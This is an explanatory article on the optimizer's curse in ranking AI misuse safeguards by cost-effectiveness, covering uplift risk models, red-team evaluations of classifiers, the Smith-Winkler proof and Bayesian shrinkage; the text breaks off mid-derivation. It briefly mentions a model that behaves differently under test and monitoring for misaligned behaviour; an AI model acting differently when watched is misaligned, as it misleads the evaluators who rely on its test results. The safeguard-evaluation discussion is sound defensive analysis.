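# The optimizer's curse in choosing the most cost-effective AI safeguard

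## How a safeguard's cost-effectiveness is estimated

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of an option chosen for having the best estimate to turn out worse than that estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it appears even when every estimate is unbiased. It can affect any choice based on imperfect estimates, including how to protect an AI system from misuse.

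Suppose that a safety team at an AI company has tested five safeguards for its chatbot and can pay for one. The team estimates how many dollars of expected harm each safeguard prevents per dollar spent, and the results range from 1.5 to 4. The safeguard that scored 4 looks like the best choice, but its score is probably too high, even if nobody on the team made a mistake. A safeguard can score highest because it works well or because it was lucky in testing, for example if the attackers performed worse than usual or the test questions happened to suit it. Usually both contribute to the top score. The overestimate is likely to be larger when the team compares more safeguards or uses less precise tests.

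### Values, estimates and errors

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from an AI system. Examples include a classifier (a model that screens requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones), user vetting, and a rule about who may approve a release. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 distinct measures from 13 frameworks by governments, standards bodies and research groups.

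The true value of a safeguard is the expected value one would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power (*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*). Nobody ever observes this value, and even good approximations are scarce for AI safeguards. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds important gaps in the evidence on how well these safeguards work in the real world, partly because models and attackers change too quickly for realistic testing. A team therefore has only an estimate, which is the value that a limited analysis or test assigns to the safeguard. The estimate equals the true value plus an error.

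Errors come in two kinds, noise and bias. Noise varies from one repetition of a test to the next and averages out over many repetitions. In its vocabulary, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) calls this random error, the part that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner". Bias is the error that every repetition shares. For example, if the testers know only old attacks, the safeguard will look too strong however often they rerun the test.

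The standard error is the typical size of the noise in an estimate. If a safeguard blocks 90 of 100 independent attacks, the estimated blocking rate is 0.90 and its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03. Testing four times as many attacks would halve the standard error but would not change any bias.

A standard error also depends on what the tester counts as a repetition. The US standards institute NIST addresses this in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the guide distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A team that reruns the same 100 attacks learns how much the results vary from run to run, but not how they would differ with other attacks, such as those real attackers will use.

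### From red-team hours to risk removed

A blocking rate still has to be converted into an amount of risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the missing step as a way to get from measured effectiveness to a decision about deployment. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one way to do this for a hypothetical developer. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.) The paper considers a misuser with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

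Experts on the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, people the developer pays to attack its own system, then tries to get the guarded assistant to fulfil them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant). For each red-teamer, the developer plots a curve relating hours spent on evasion to requests fulfilled. Red-teamers keep their accounts during this test, but the developer adds time to their recorded hours for every ban they would have received. A second red team measures how much time a misuser loses to a ban. The developer then merges and extrapolates the curves to estimate E(r), the total time a misuser must spend on evasion to get r requests fulfilled.

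The uplift model turns this time into risk. It needs a time-cost curve p(t), the probability that a misuser succeeds after putting in time t, and a "willingness to pay" distribution f(t), which describes how long misusers keep going before they stop. With *a* attempts a year and damage *D* per success, the yearly risk is

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant (R_none), with the unguarded assistant (R_pre) and with the guarded one (R_post). Only the curve p changes between them. (In the paper's printed formula for R_none, the curve carries the label of the unguarded assistant, apparently a slip.) The safeguard enters through one equation, in which Q is the number of requests a misuser makes per unit of time:

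$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

A misuser who would have reached a given chance of success after r requests still reaches it, but later by the evasion time E(r). The whole curve shifts to the right, and some misusers give up before they succeed.

Clymer and colleagues report R_post − R_none, the risk that the guarded assistant adds. This matches the definition of harmful capability uplift in Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a ratio, the probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the probability without it. The numerator of a cost-effectiveness estimate is instead the risk the safeguard removes, R_pre − R_post.

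Suppose, for illustration, that misusers make 20 attempts a year and each success causes $100 million of damage. Half the misusers stop after 10 weeks and half after 30. With the unguarded assistant, each week of work adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, so the two groups reach 2% and 6%, an average of 4%, and R_pre is $80 million a year. If a safeguard takes up each misuser's first five weeks, the groups reach only 1% and 5%. The average falls to 3% and R_post is $60 million, so the safeguard removes $20 million of expected harm a year. If each week of work without any assistant adds 0.05 points, R_none is $20 million, and the guarded assistant still adds $40 million of expected harm a year.

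In this equation, a strong enough safeguard pushes R_post below R_none, because the equation leaves out the misuser's option to stop looking for a way past the safeguard and go back to textbooks and search engines. An analyst should therefore cap the risk removed at R_pre − R_none, which is $60 million here.

Errors enter at every step. One red-teamer may find a working attack in an afternoon that another misses for a month, but a larger red team averages out this noise. In the example, a test that puts the evasion time at six weeks when it is really five raises the estimated benefit from $20 million to $24 million. The experts' choice of requests is also partly luck. But if they all chose requests that are unusually easy to recognise, the error is a bias, and adding red-teamers won't remove it. Bias can also come from a red team that is bored or holds shares in the company, from extrapolating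 beyond the hours anyone tested, and from a model that behaves differently under test.

Another bias comes from the baseline. A safeguard should get credit only for what it adds, but the model behind it often refuses harmful requests unaided. The figures in the title of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) show how widely a guardrail's own share of the refusals credited to it can vary. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) studied biology assistants and found two set-ups that seemed to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones well. It attributed the effect to the model's provider, because the safeguards added downstream had changed the results by −4.3 and 0.0 points.

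Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the willingness to pay. Another panel of experts would give different answers, so this is noise across panels, but a team that uses one panel's answers in all five estimates gives them all the same bias. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a different chain of the same kind to estimate that a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would enable $8.25 billion of harm from ransomware against smaller firms. That figure assumes that AI adds attempts equal to a tenth of the existing volume and that 30% of them succeed. One of the paper's success rates is 6 out of 10, taken from a more recent evaluation, while an earlier one found 3 out of 10. With ten runs each, chance alone could easily produce that gap.

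The uplift model holds the number of attempts fixed, so its estimates leave out any benefit from deterring people from trying. It also lets the assistant affect risk only through the time an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, and they call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, which seems right as long as nobody treats its output as precise.

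Their remedy is to make each assumption conservative, so that any error overstates the danger. This deliberate bias suits a developer who must show that risk stays below a limit. It suits a cost-effectiveness estimate much less well, because some cautious choices lower the estimate and others raise it. A red team more skilled than real novices shortens the evasion time and makes the safeguard look less useful. A high guess at the number of attempts inflates both R_pre and R_post, which makes the safeguard look more useful. Cautious choices can also multiply. If three inputs are each double their true value, their product is eight times too high. A National Academies appendix on environmental regulation cites Cullen's finding that such compounding is dramatic in some cases and slight in others. Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf".

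### What the safeguard costs

The denominator includes at least computing, staff, wrongly refused requests and delay. Developers most often report the computing cost, which is also an estimate. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic sampled 1,000 exchanges from real traffic, counted the tokens (word fragments) that their classifiers would process, and multiplied by the list prices for Anthropic's models. This gave an overhead of 23.7%. Sampling adds noise to the estimate, and list prices may add bias, since what a company charges for computing need not equal what it pays. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for language models, reports that Anthropic puts the overhead of the next generation of classifiers at roughly 1%. It also cites OpenAI's remark that monitoring its GPT-6 Astra model for misaligned behaviour has a significant computing cost.

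Staff costs include testing. Anthropic's red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the latest version of these classifiers, about a working year for one person. Bounties for outside attackers, reviews of flagged accounts and the vetting of users add to these costs. Delay also matters, because users wait while a classifier runs. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety model alongside the conversation to keep the wait short, and it uses faster classifiers to choose what that model checks.

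The cost of wrongly refused requests is the hardest to estimate, and leaving it out can reverse a comparison between safeguards. In one condition that *0%, 45%, or 99%* examined, a defence called SAGE cost less per query than its rival ECSO, which cost under a tenth of a cent, but SAGE also refused between 76% and 100% of harmless requests.

Estimates of the refusal rate have both kinds of error. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a prompt that primes a model to refuse. On 100 harmless requests, the model refused 8% without the prompt and 39% with it, so the prompt added about 31 points. The 95% interval around the 39% figure, from 30% to 49%, reflects the noise. On 400 requests from another collection, OR-Bench, the model with the prompt refused 86%. Sampling more requests from either set would not close the gap between 39% and 86%, and a company's own traffic may resemble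 neither set.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the compute use, refusals and red-team results of four systems that Anthropic built. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
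|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production grade | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The production-grade system is by far the cheapest to run, but it refuses more queries than the two systems above it. Whether it is the cheapest overall depends on the cost assigned to each refusal, which none of the tests measured. It also has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery, and a second would have put it behind both the exchange classifier and the cascade. The tests also differed in which model was guarded and in the terms of the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of model between the first two tests mattered much, but if it had any effect, a rerun under the same conditions would repeat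 that bias.

In the invented example, the safeguard costs $2 million a year in computing, $1 million in staff, $1.5 million in wrongly refused requests and $0.5 million in delay. It removes $20 million of expected harm for $5 million, so its score is 4, the highest on the team's list. The $1.5 million is based on a loss of one dollar per wrongly refused request. At three dollars per request, the total cost is $8 million and the score drops to 2.5.

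Dividing by a noisy cost estimate biases a safeguard's score slightly upward, even before anyone chooses between safeguards. Suppose a safeguard has a benefit of 20 units and a true cost of $5 million, so its correct score is 4 units per million dollars. If the cost estimate is unbiased but comes out at $4 million half the time and $6 million the other half, the score is either 5 or about 3.3, which averages about 4.2.

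### Ranking, approval and residual risk

A team can use the final estimate to rank safeguards, to decide whether one is worth its cost, or to state the residual risk (the risk that remains once the safeguard is in place). An error that is harmless in one of these uses can be serious in another.

Ranking safeguards correctly only requires getting their order right. If the experts guessed 20 attempts a year and the true number is 5, the benefit of every safeguard against that kind of misuse falls to a quarter of its estimate, but their order doesn't change. Errors that differ between safeguards can change the ranking, such as those caused by how lucky each red team was or by test questions that suit one classifier. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, makes this point in terms of regret, the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option chosen.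 Regret is zero when the experimenter picks the best treatment, however wrong its estimated effect is. An experimenter who wants to know the winner's actual effect, or its gain over the existing treatment, also needs an accurate estimate.

Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends on how much harm it removes per dollar, which a ranking doesn't show. With 5 attempts a year instead of 20, the team's best safeguard removes $5 million of harm for $5 million, and the other four cost more than they save. The ranking is still correct, but the money might have done more good elsewhere.

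A regulator who has set a limit needs the residual risk in absolute terms, either as R_post or as the part of it above R_none. The safeguard's cost does not affect this estimate, but every error in the chain does, and overestimating the safeguard's effect leads to underestimating the danger. If the test found five weeks of evasion time and real misusers need only four, the score should have been 3.2 instead of 4, and the remaining risk is $64 million a year, not the $60 million in the team's report.

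## Why the option with the best estimate is overestimated

Smith and Winkler proved that the highest estimate is too high on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. The proof uses only two inequalities.

### The theorem and its proof

Let μ₁, …, μₙ be the true values of n options and V₁, …, Vₙ their estimates. Each estimate is unbiased: whatever the true values happen to be, Vᵢ would average μᵢ over many repetitions of the test. The team chooses option i\*, the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler proved that the expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value, is never negative:

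$$E\big[V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\big]\;\ge\;0$$

The proof compares the chosen option with j\*, the option that is truly best. Nobody has to know which one that is.

$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\;\ge\;V_{i^*}-\mu_{j^*}\;\ge\;V_{j^*}-\mu_{j^*}$$

The first inequality holds because j\* has the highest true value, so subtracting its value leaves no more than subtracting the value of i\*. The second holds because i\* has the highest estimate. The last expression is the error in the estimate of j\*, which averages zero because the test results don't affect which option is j\*. The first expression is at least as large as the last in every test, so its average can't be below zero.

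For example, if safeguards A and B have true scores of 3 and 2.5, and a test estimates them at 2.8 and 4, the team picks B. The three expressions are then 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, 4 − 3 = 1 and 2.8 − 3 = −0.2. If another test estimates A at 3.4 and B at 2.1, the team picks A and all three expressions equal 0.4. Over many tests, the third expression averages zero, while the first is sometimes equal to the third and sometimes larger.

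*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer (2019)*, a blog post that walks through the proof, adds that the average is exactly zero only when the team is certain to choose correctly. That needs a small amendment, because among equally good options no choice is wrong and the disappointment is still positive. It is positive whenever some other option has a chance of outscoring j\*. (If several options tie for best, j\* can be any one of them.)

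The proof doesn't require normally distributed noise, independent errors or equally precise tests. The estimates don't have to be exactly unbiased either, since an upward bias in the estimate of j\* would strengthen the result. A downward bias could offset the overestimation, which matters for a team that makes cautious assumptions.

The chosen option's estimate is biased upward even when each option's estimate is unbiased, because which option is chosen depends on the test results. Safeguard A's estimate averages A's true value over all tests of A, but it averages more than that over the tests in which A comes first. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse*, a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), was puzzled for a long time by how a mixture of unbiased estimates could be biased, and then saw that the chosen option is itself random.

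Gelman stresses that the curse affects the estimate but doesn't make the decision a bad one. If a team knows nothing else about its safeguards and has tested them all equally precisely, the one with the highest score is still the best choice, but the team should expect its true value to be lower than its score.

### Oil leases and the winner's curse

The idea was described before it had its name, in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971) by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. They wanted to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had paid oil companies less than the local credit union would have. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) retells their argument. When several companies estimate the value of the same tract, the one with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. The winner therefore tends to be a company that overestimated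 the tract, even if the estimates are right on average. The engineers suggested that a bidder who beats 50 rivals has more reason to worry than one who beats two or three.

Economists call this the winner's curse, and Thaler distinguishes two versions of it. In one, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the winner estimated, so the winner is disappointed but may still profit. The milder version has the same mathematics as the optimizer's curse, except that rival companies each estimate the value of one tract, whereas in the optimizer's curse one team estimates the value of several options.

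The safety team's choice still differs from the auction in three important ways. A bidder sees only its own estimate and has to guess what winning would imply about the others, whereas the team sees all the estimates it is choosing between. A bidder with more rivals must also bid higher to win but should trust its estimate less if it does, while the team has no rivals. Finally, the team's options differ in true value, whereas the tract in Thaler's account is worth the same to every bidder.

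The evidence from the Gulf is mixed. Thaler reports that Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen found an average loss of $192,128 per lease on 1,223 leases from 1954 to 1969. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales with different assumptions about prices and discount rates, and found that the companies made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids, which fits the winner's curse whether or not the leases were profitable overall.

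In an experiment, researchers can know exactly what the object is worth. In *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson had business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. According to Thaler, the students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01. Selecting the highest bid more than offset the students' large downward bias. A safety team that makes every estimate cautious therefore can't assume that the caution outweighs the effect of picking the top score.

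*A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates for Capital Investment Projects* (Brown, 1974) describes a similar bias within a single firm. Firms adopt the projects with high estimates and drop the others, so the estimates for adopted projects look too optimistic afterwards. Harrison and March (1984) called the difference between the outcome and the estimate "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler built on both papers. Gelman, Rogard and Lu independently published on the same bias in *Evaluation of Multilevel Decision Trees* (2007).

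### How large the overestimate is

Bazerman and Samuelson found that the winner's curse in auctions depends on how uncertain the object's value is and on how many people bid. For a safety team, these correspond to the standard error of its tests and the number of safeguards it compares.

In the simplest case, the options have equal true values, and their estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have the same standard deviation. With two options, the larger estimate equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. Since that average is unbiased, the expected overestimate is half the expected gap, or 1/√π (about 0.56) standard errors.

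For more options, Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the distribution of the top estimate. If F(v) is the probability that one estimate falls below v, then all n fall below v with probability F(v)ⁿ. At the true value, F is one half. The best of ten equal options therefore scores above its true value in all but one case in 1,024. Smith and Winkler's figures for the average overestimate, which Ben-Haim reproduces, are:

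| Number of equal options | Expected disappointment (standard errors) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Each further option adds less to the overestimate than the one before, and with 30 options the average overestimate is about 2 standard errors. The same calculation applies to the engineers' question about the 50 rivals. A company overestimates the tract's value by about one standard error on average when it beats two or three others, and by about 2.3 when it beats 50.

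The overestimate can be large. Suppose that ten classifiers each block 90% of attacks, and a team tests each one on 100 different attacks, so the standard error is 3 percentage points. The best of the ten will score about 94% on average. If the team takes that score at face value, it will estimate that about 6% of attacks get through when the true share is 10%, understating the residual risk by about two fifths.

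The overestimates also add up when a team makes several choices. Gelman, Rogard and Lu studied decision trees, in which an analyst picks the branch that looks better at many points and then averages over the whole tree. A company also makes a series of choices when it assembles a safety plan. If it makes 25 choices, each between two equally good measures, and adds up the estimates for the measures it picked, the total is about 14 standard errors too high. The noise in that total is only about 4 standard errors, because noise partly cancels in a sum and the overestimates don't.

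Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because even perfect estimates couldn't tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −D, 0 and D, measured in standard errors, but their 2006 paper printed the wrong results. They traced the mistake to their simulation model in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Ben-Haim's notes reproduced the old figures twelve years later, so readers may still come across them.

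| Separation D | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment, corrected | Figure printed in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 1.6 | 87% | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The correction matters because the old figures made the overestimate look minor whenever the options differed at all. At D = 1, the team picks the right option 73% of the time, but the winner's estimate is on average more than half a standard error too high. For example, if three classifiers truly block 87%, 90% and 93% of attacks and the standard error is 3 points, the winner's score is about 1.6 points too high on average. The overestimate remains even when the team picks the right option, because the best option is more likely to win when chance raised its score.

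When estimates differ in precision, a winning estimate deserves more suspicion if it is less precise. Suppose two safeguards have equal true value, but the estimate for the well-tested one has a standard error of 1 and the estimate for the newer, little-tested one has a standard error of 3. Each has the higher estimate half the time. When the well-tested safeguard wins, its estimate is about 0.25 too high on average, but when the newer one wins, its estimate is about 2.3 too high. Shrinkage, covered in the next section, uses this difference.

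### When the estimates share their errors

All these figures assume independent errors, but estimates for similar options usually share some errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, which all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. Similarly, a safety team may use one panel's guess at the number of attacks for every safeguard on its list.

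Their illustration has two options of equal true value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The team picks the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the team picks a high one. Both are too low the other 25% of the time, so the chosen estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overestimate is zero. If the errors are always opposite, the team always picks the estimate that is too high, and the overestimate is the full amount.

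An error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which option wins, so only errors that differ between options contribute to the curse. For equal options with normal errors and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the expected disappointment is the figure in the first table multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The expected disappointment can't be negative, however the errors are related. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks (2026)* notes this for machine-learning models scored on the same validation set.

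This is a reason to test all safeguards against the same attacks. If the sample happens to contain easy attacks, every score goes up, and the comparison suffers less than if only one safeguard had faced them. But every blocking rate is still too high, including the winner's, so a regulator who relies on that rate will underestimate the residual risk.

Sharing a limited resource between evaluations can make the curse worse, because it can make their errors negatively correlated. If two safeguards split 100 hours of a red team's time, more time on one leaves less for the other. The safeguard that is tested less then looks stronger, while the other looks weaker.

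### The options that lost

The theorem also implies that the worst-looking option's estimate is too low on average, because multiplying all values and estimates by −1 makes that option the best-looking one, and the same proof then applies. Among ten equal options with independent normal errors, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54 standard errors too low. If ten identical classifiers each block 90% of attacks and each is tested on 100 attacks, their scores would typically range from about 85% to 94%, and the team might well discard the lowest-scoring one as clearly inferior.

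The rejected options as a group are underestimated on average. If every estimate is unbiased, the errors of all the options add up to zero on average, so the average overestimate of the chosen option equals the combined average underestimate of the rest. With ten equal options, the nine rejected ones are underestimated by an average of about 0.17 standard errors each.

Teams are unlikely to discover these underestimates. A company may notice that the safeguard it chose works less well than expected, but it rarely deploys one it rejected. Even if its tests were fair, it will therefore see disappointments but rarely learn that a rejected option was better than estimated.

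Overestimation can occur even when a team considers only one safeguard. Suppose the team tests the safeguard and adopts it only if the estimated benefit exceeds the cost. It is then choosing between the safeguard and doing nothing, which has a known net benefit of zero. If the safeguard's true net benefit is also zero and the estimation error is normally distributed around zero, the team adopts it half the time. The estimate is too high by an average of 0.8 standard errors when the team adopts the safeguard, and too low by the same amount when it doesn't.

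### Overestimation and regret

The proof contains three different gaps, which *Valuing Winners* defines separately:

- Overestimation against the chosen option is V_{i\*} − μ_{i\*}, the winner's estimate minus its own true value. Its average is the expected disappointment.
- Overestimation against the best option is V_{i\*} − μ_{j\*}, the winner's estimate minus the highest true value among all the options.
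- Regret is μ_{j\*} − μ_{i\*}, the value lost by not choosing the best option.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the third:

$$\big(V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\big)-\big(V_{i^*}-\mu_{j^*}\big)=\mu_{j^*}-\mu_{i^*}$$

In the earlier example, the team chose B, whose test estimate was 4. B was worth 2.5 and A was worth 3, so the estimate was 1.5 above the worth of the safeguard the team got and 1 above the worth of the best one available. The regret was 0.5, the difference between what A and B were worth.

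The identity may also explain the error in Smith and Winkler's original table. Their simulation seems to have subtracted the true value of the best option instead of the true value of the chosen one. Calculating the average overestimation that way gives about 0.22 at D = 1 and 0.05 at D = 2, which match the figures they printed. If this was the error, the difference between the two columns is the average regret. At D = 2 this difference is 0.16, which fits an 8% chance of choosing an option worth 2 less.

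In the table, disappointment is largest when the options are equal, but regret is then zero because every choice is as good as any other. Regret is largest, about a third of a standard error, when D is around 0.8. There the options differ enough for a wrong choice to matter, but not enough for the test to prevent most mistakes. At D = 2, most of the small remaining disappointment is regret.

The first gap matters to anyone predicting how the chosen safeguard will perform. The second helps in judging the whole list, because it measures how far the top reported score exceeds what even the best option could deliver. Berman, Zhang and Zhao use simulations to compare corrections for all three quantities and find that no single method is best for all of them.

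### Ratios and net benefits

A noisy cost estimate biases a cost-effectiveness ratio upward even before selection, and the bias grows quickly as the estimate gets worse. If a true cost of 1 is equally likely to be estimated at 0.5 or 1.5, then 1/cost is either 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33. The average is above the true value of 1 because underestimating the cost by half doubles the ratio, whereas overestimating it by half reduces the ratio by only a third.

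Choosing the safeguard with the highest estimated ratio of benefit to cost adds a further error. Suppose ten safeguards each have a true cost of 1 and a true benefit of 1. The team knows the benefits exactly, but each cost estimate independently has a 50% chance of being 0.5 and is otherwise too high. In all but one case in 1,024, at least one safeguard will have the low estimate, so the winner's estimated ratio will be 2 although its true ratio is 1. Ranking by ratio tends to select safeguards whose costs the team has underestimated.

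Builders who bid for contracts face the same problem, since the lowest bidder has often underestimated the cost of the work. Thaler describes laboratory auctions of this kind, run by Dyer, Kagel and Levin, in which participants lost money in both small and large groups. Managers from construction firms did no better than students. The experimenters suspected that the managers avoid such losses in their own trade by using rules of thumb, which didn't carry over to the laboratory. Experience with budgets may therefore not protect a team pricing an unfamiliar kind of safeguard.

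Such estimates are often the product of several uncertain inputs, so their errors multiply. If three independent inputs each have a standard error of a factor of 1.9, measured on a logarithmic scale, their product has a standard error of a factor of about 3. An estimate that is off by one standard error is then either about three times the true value or about a third of it.

On that scale the errors add, and the first table applies again. The best of ten equal options is 1.54 standard errors too high on average, which corresponds to a factor of

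$$3^{1.54}\approx 5.4$$

With ten options, a winning safeguard that really prevents $1 of harm per dollar would typically be estimated to prevent about $5.40. The typical overestimate is a factor of about 1.9 with two options and about 3.6 with five. These figures are geometric means; the arithmetic mean for ten options is higher, about 6.8, because a few very large overestimates raise it.

A team can avoid part of the problem by ranking safeguards by net benefit, the benefit minus the cost. If both estimates are unbiased, so is their difference. If a safeguard has a benefit of $20 million and a cost estimate of $4 million or $6 million, its estimated net benefit is $16 million or $14 million, which averages to the correct $15 million. The optimizer's curse remains because the team still picks the highest estimate, but the estimates are no longer too high on average before the team chooses.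 Subtracting the cost doesn't remove bias in the benefit estimate, however. If errors are normal on the logarithmic scale, with a typical factor of 3, a benefit estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low averages about 1.8 times the true value.

Ranking by ratio and ranking by net benefit also suit different decisions. Suppose one safeguard removes $20 million of harm for $5 million, and a second removes $3 million for $0.5 million. The second has the better benefit-cost ratio (6 against 4), but the first has the larger net benefit ($15 million against $2.5 million). A team that can afford either but adopt only one should prefer the first. A team with a fixed budget and many small measures to fund will do better using the ratio, because it measures how much harm each dollar removes.

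However, net benefit is more sensitive to errors that all the benefit estimates share. If there are 5 attempts a year instead of the assumed 20, the ratios fall to 1 and 1.5, but their order doesn't change. The first safeguard's net benefit falls to zero and the second's to $0.25 million, which reverses the ranking by net benefit.

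## Correcting the estimates with a prior

The right amount to subtract from the best score depends on how much the options really differ. The table for equal options gives 1.54 standard errors for the best of ten, but that is right only if the ten options are equally good, and a team that believed this would have no reason to test them. Smith and Winkler put information about how much the options differ into a prior, a probability distribution for the true values that the team sets before it sees the present estimates. The team then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the estimates, and ranks the options by their posterior means (their expected true values given both).

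### The normal model

Suppose that the true values of safeguards of a given kind follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, the true spread. A test of safeguard i yields an estimate Vᵢ that is normally distributed around the true value μᵢ, with standard error sᵢ:

$$\mu_i\sim N(m,\tau^2),\qquad V_i\mid\mu_i\sim N(\mu_i,s_i^2)$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities. As a function of μᵢ, the product is proportional to

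$$\exp\left\{-\tfrac12\left[\frac{(V_i-\mu_i)^2}{s_i^2}+\frac{(\mu_i-m)^2}{\tau^2}\right]\right\}$$

The expression in square brackets is quadratic in μᵢ, so the posterior distribution is also normal, and its mean is the μᵢ that makes the brackets smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\mu_i=a_iV_i+(1-a_i)\,m,\qquad a_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}$$

This correction, called shrinkage, puts the posterior mean between the estimate and the prior mean, and closer to the prior mean when the estimate is noisier. Estimates with standard error s vary across safeguards with variance τ² + s². Only τ² comes from real differences, so the weight a is the share of the variance that is real. If the noise is as large as the true spread, a is one half, and the team should expect a safeguard's true lead over the average to be half its estimated lead.

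The posterior standard deviation is s√a, which is always smaller than both s and τ. Simpson (2022), in *A Recipe for Disappointment*, illustrates this with simulated education trials whose true effects average 0 with a spread of 0.5, and whose standard error is 0.25. Here a is 0.8, so a trial that reports an effect of 0.6 has an expected true effect of 0.48. The chance that the programme's true effect is harmful is about 1.5%.

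The same formula works for any set of options. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on tuning the prompts of AI systems (unrelated to the defence of that name), applies it to the measured gains from new prompts. The noise in those measurements was larger than the spread of the true gains, so the formula removes more than half of a prompt's apparent lead over the average.

### Why the expected disappointment is zero

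Let k be the option with the highest posterior mean. Once the team knows all the estimates V, it also knows k and the posterior mean of k. Only the true value remains uncertain, and its average, for a given V, is the posterior mean itself. Therefore

$$E[\hat\mu_k-\mu_k]=E_V\big[\hat\mu_k-E(\mu_k\mid V)\big]=E_V\big[\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_k\big]=0$$

The proof works for any rule that picks an option based on V alone, so k doesn't have to be the best option. The proof also doesn't require normal distributions.

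*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds a second result, which Smith and Winkler don't state explicitly: choosing by posterior means also leads to better choices. If j is the option that some other rule picks from the same estimates, then

$$E[\mu_k]-E[\mu_j]=E_V\big[\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_j\big]\ge 0$$

because k has the highest posterior mean for every V. A team that takes its estimates at face value can at most match this.

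Adjusting the estimates doesn't recreate the optimizer's curse, although one reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it only produces a new batch of estimates with the same problem. The original and adjusted estimates are unbiased in different senses. An ordinary estimate is right on average over repeated tests of a safeguard with a fixed true value. A posterior mean is right on average over all the safeguards that could have produced the team's results. The team knows the results but not the true values when it chooses, so it needs the second property. Posterior means lack the first property. Over repeated tests, a truly excellent safeguard will on average get a posterior mean below its true value, and a poor one will get a posterior mean above it.

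If the prior is very wide, a is close to 1 and the posterior means are almost the same as the estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also raises the question of how the Bayesian rule can then be free of disappointment when the face-value rule isn't. It can because the proof averages over true values that actually follow the prior. If they are spread that widely, the best option is usually far ahead of the others, so noise seldom affects the choice. If the team assumes a wide prior but the options are in fact similar, most of the disappointment remains.

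For n options with equal standard errors, the size of the leftover is easy to calculate. Let cₙ be the figure from the table for equal options (1.54 for ten), and let a′ be the weight the team uses while a is the correct one. The top estimate exceeds the prior mean by cₙ√(τ² + s²) on average, and a fraction a of that lead is real, so

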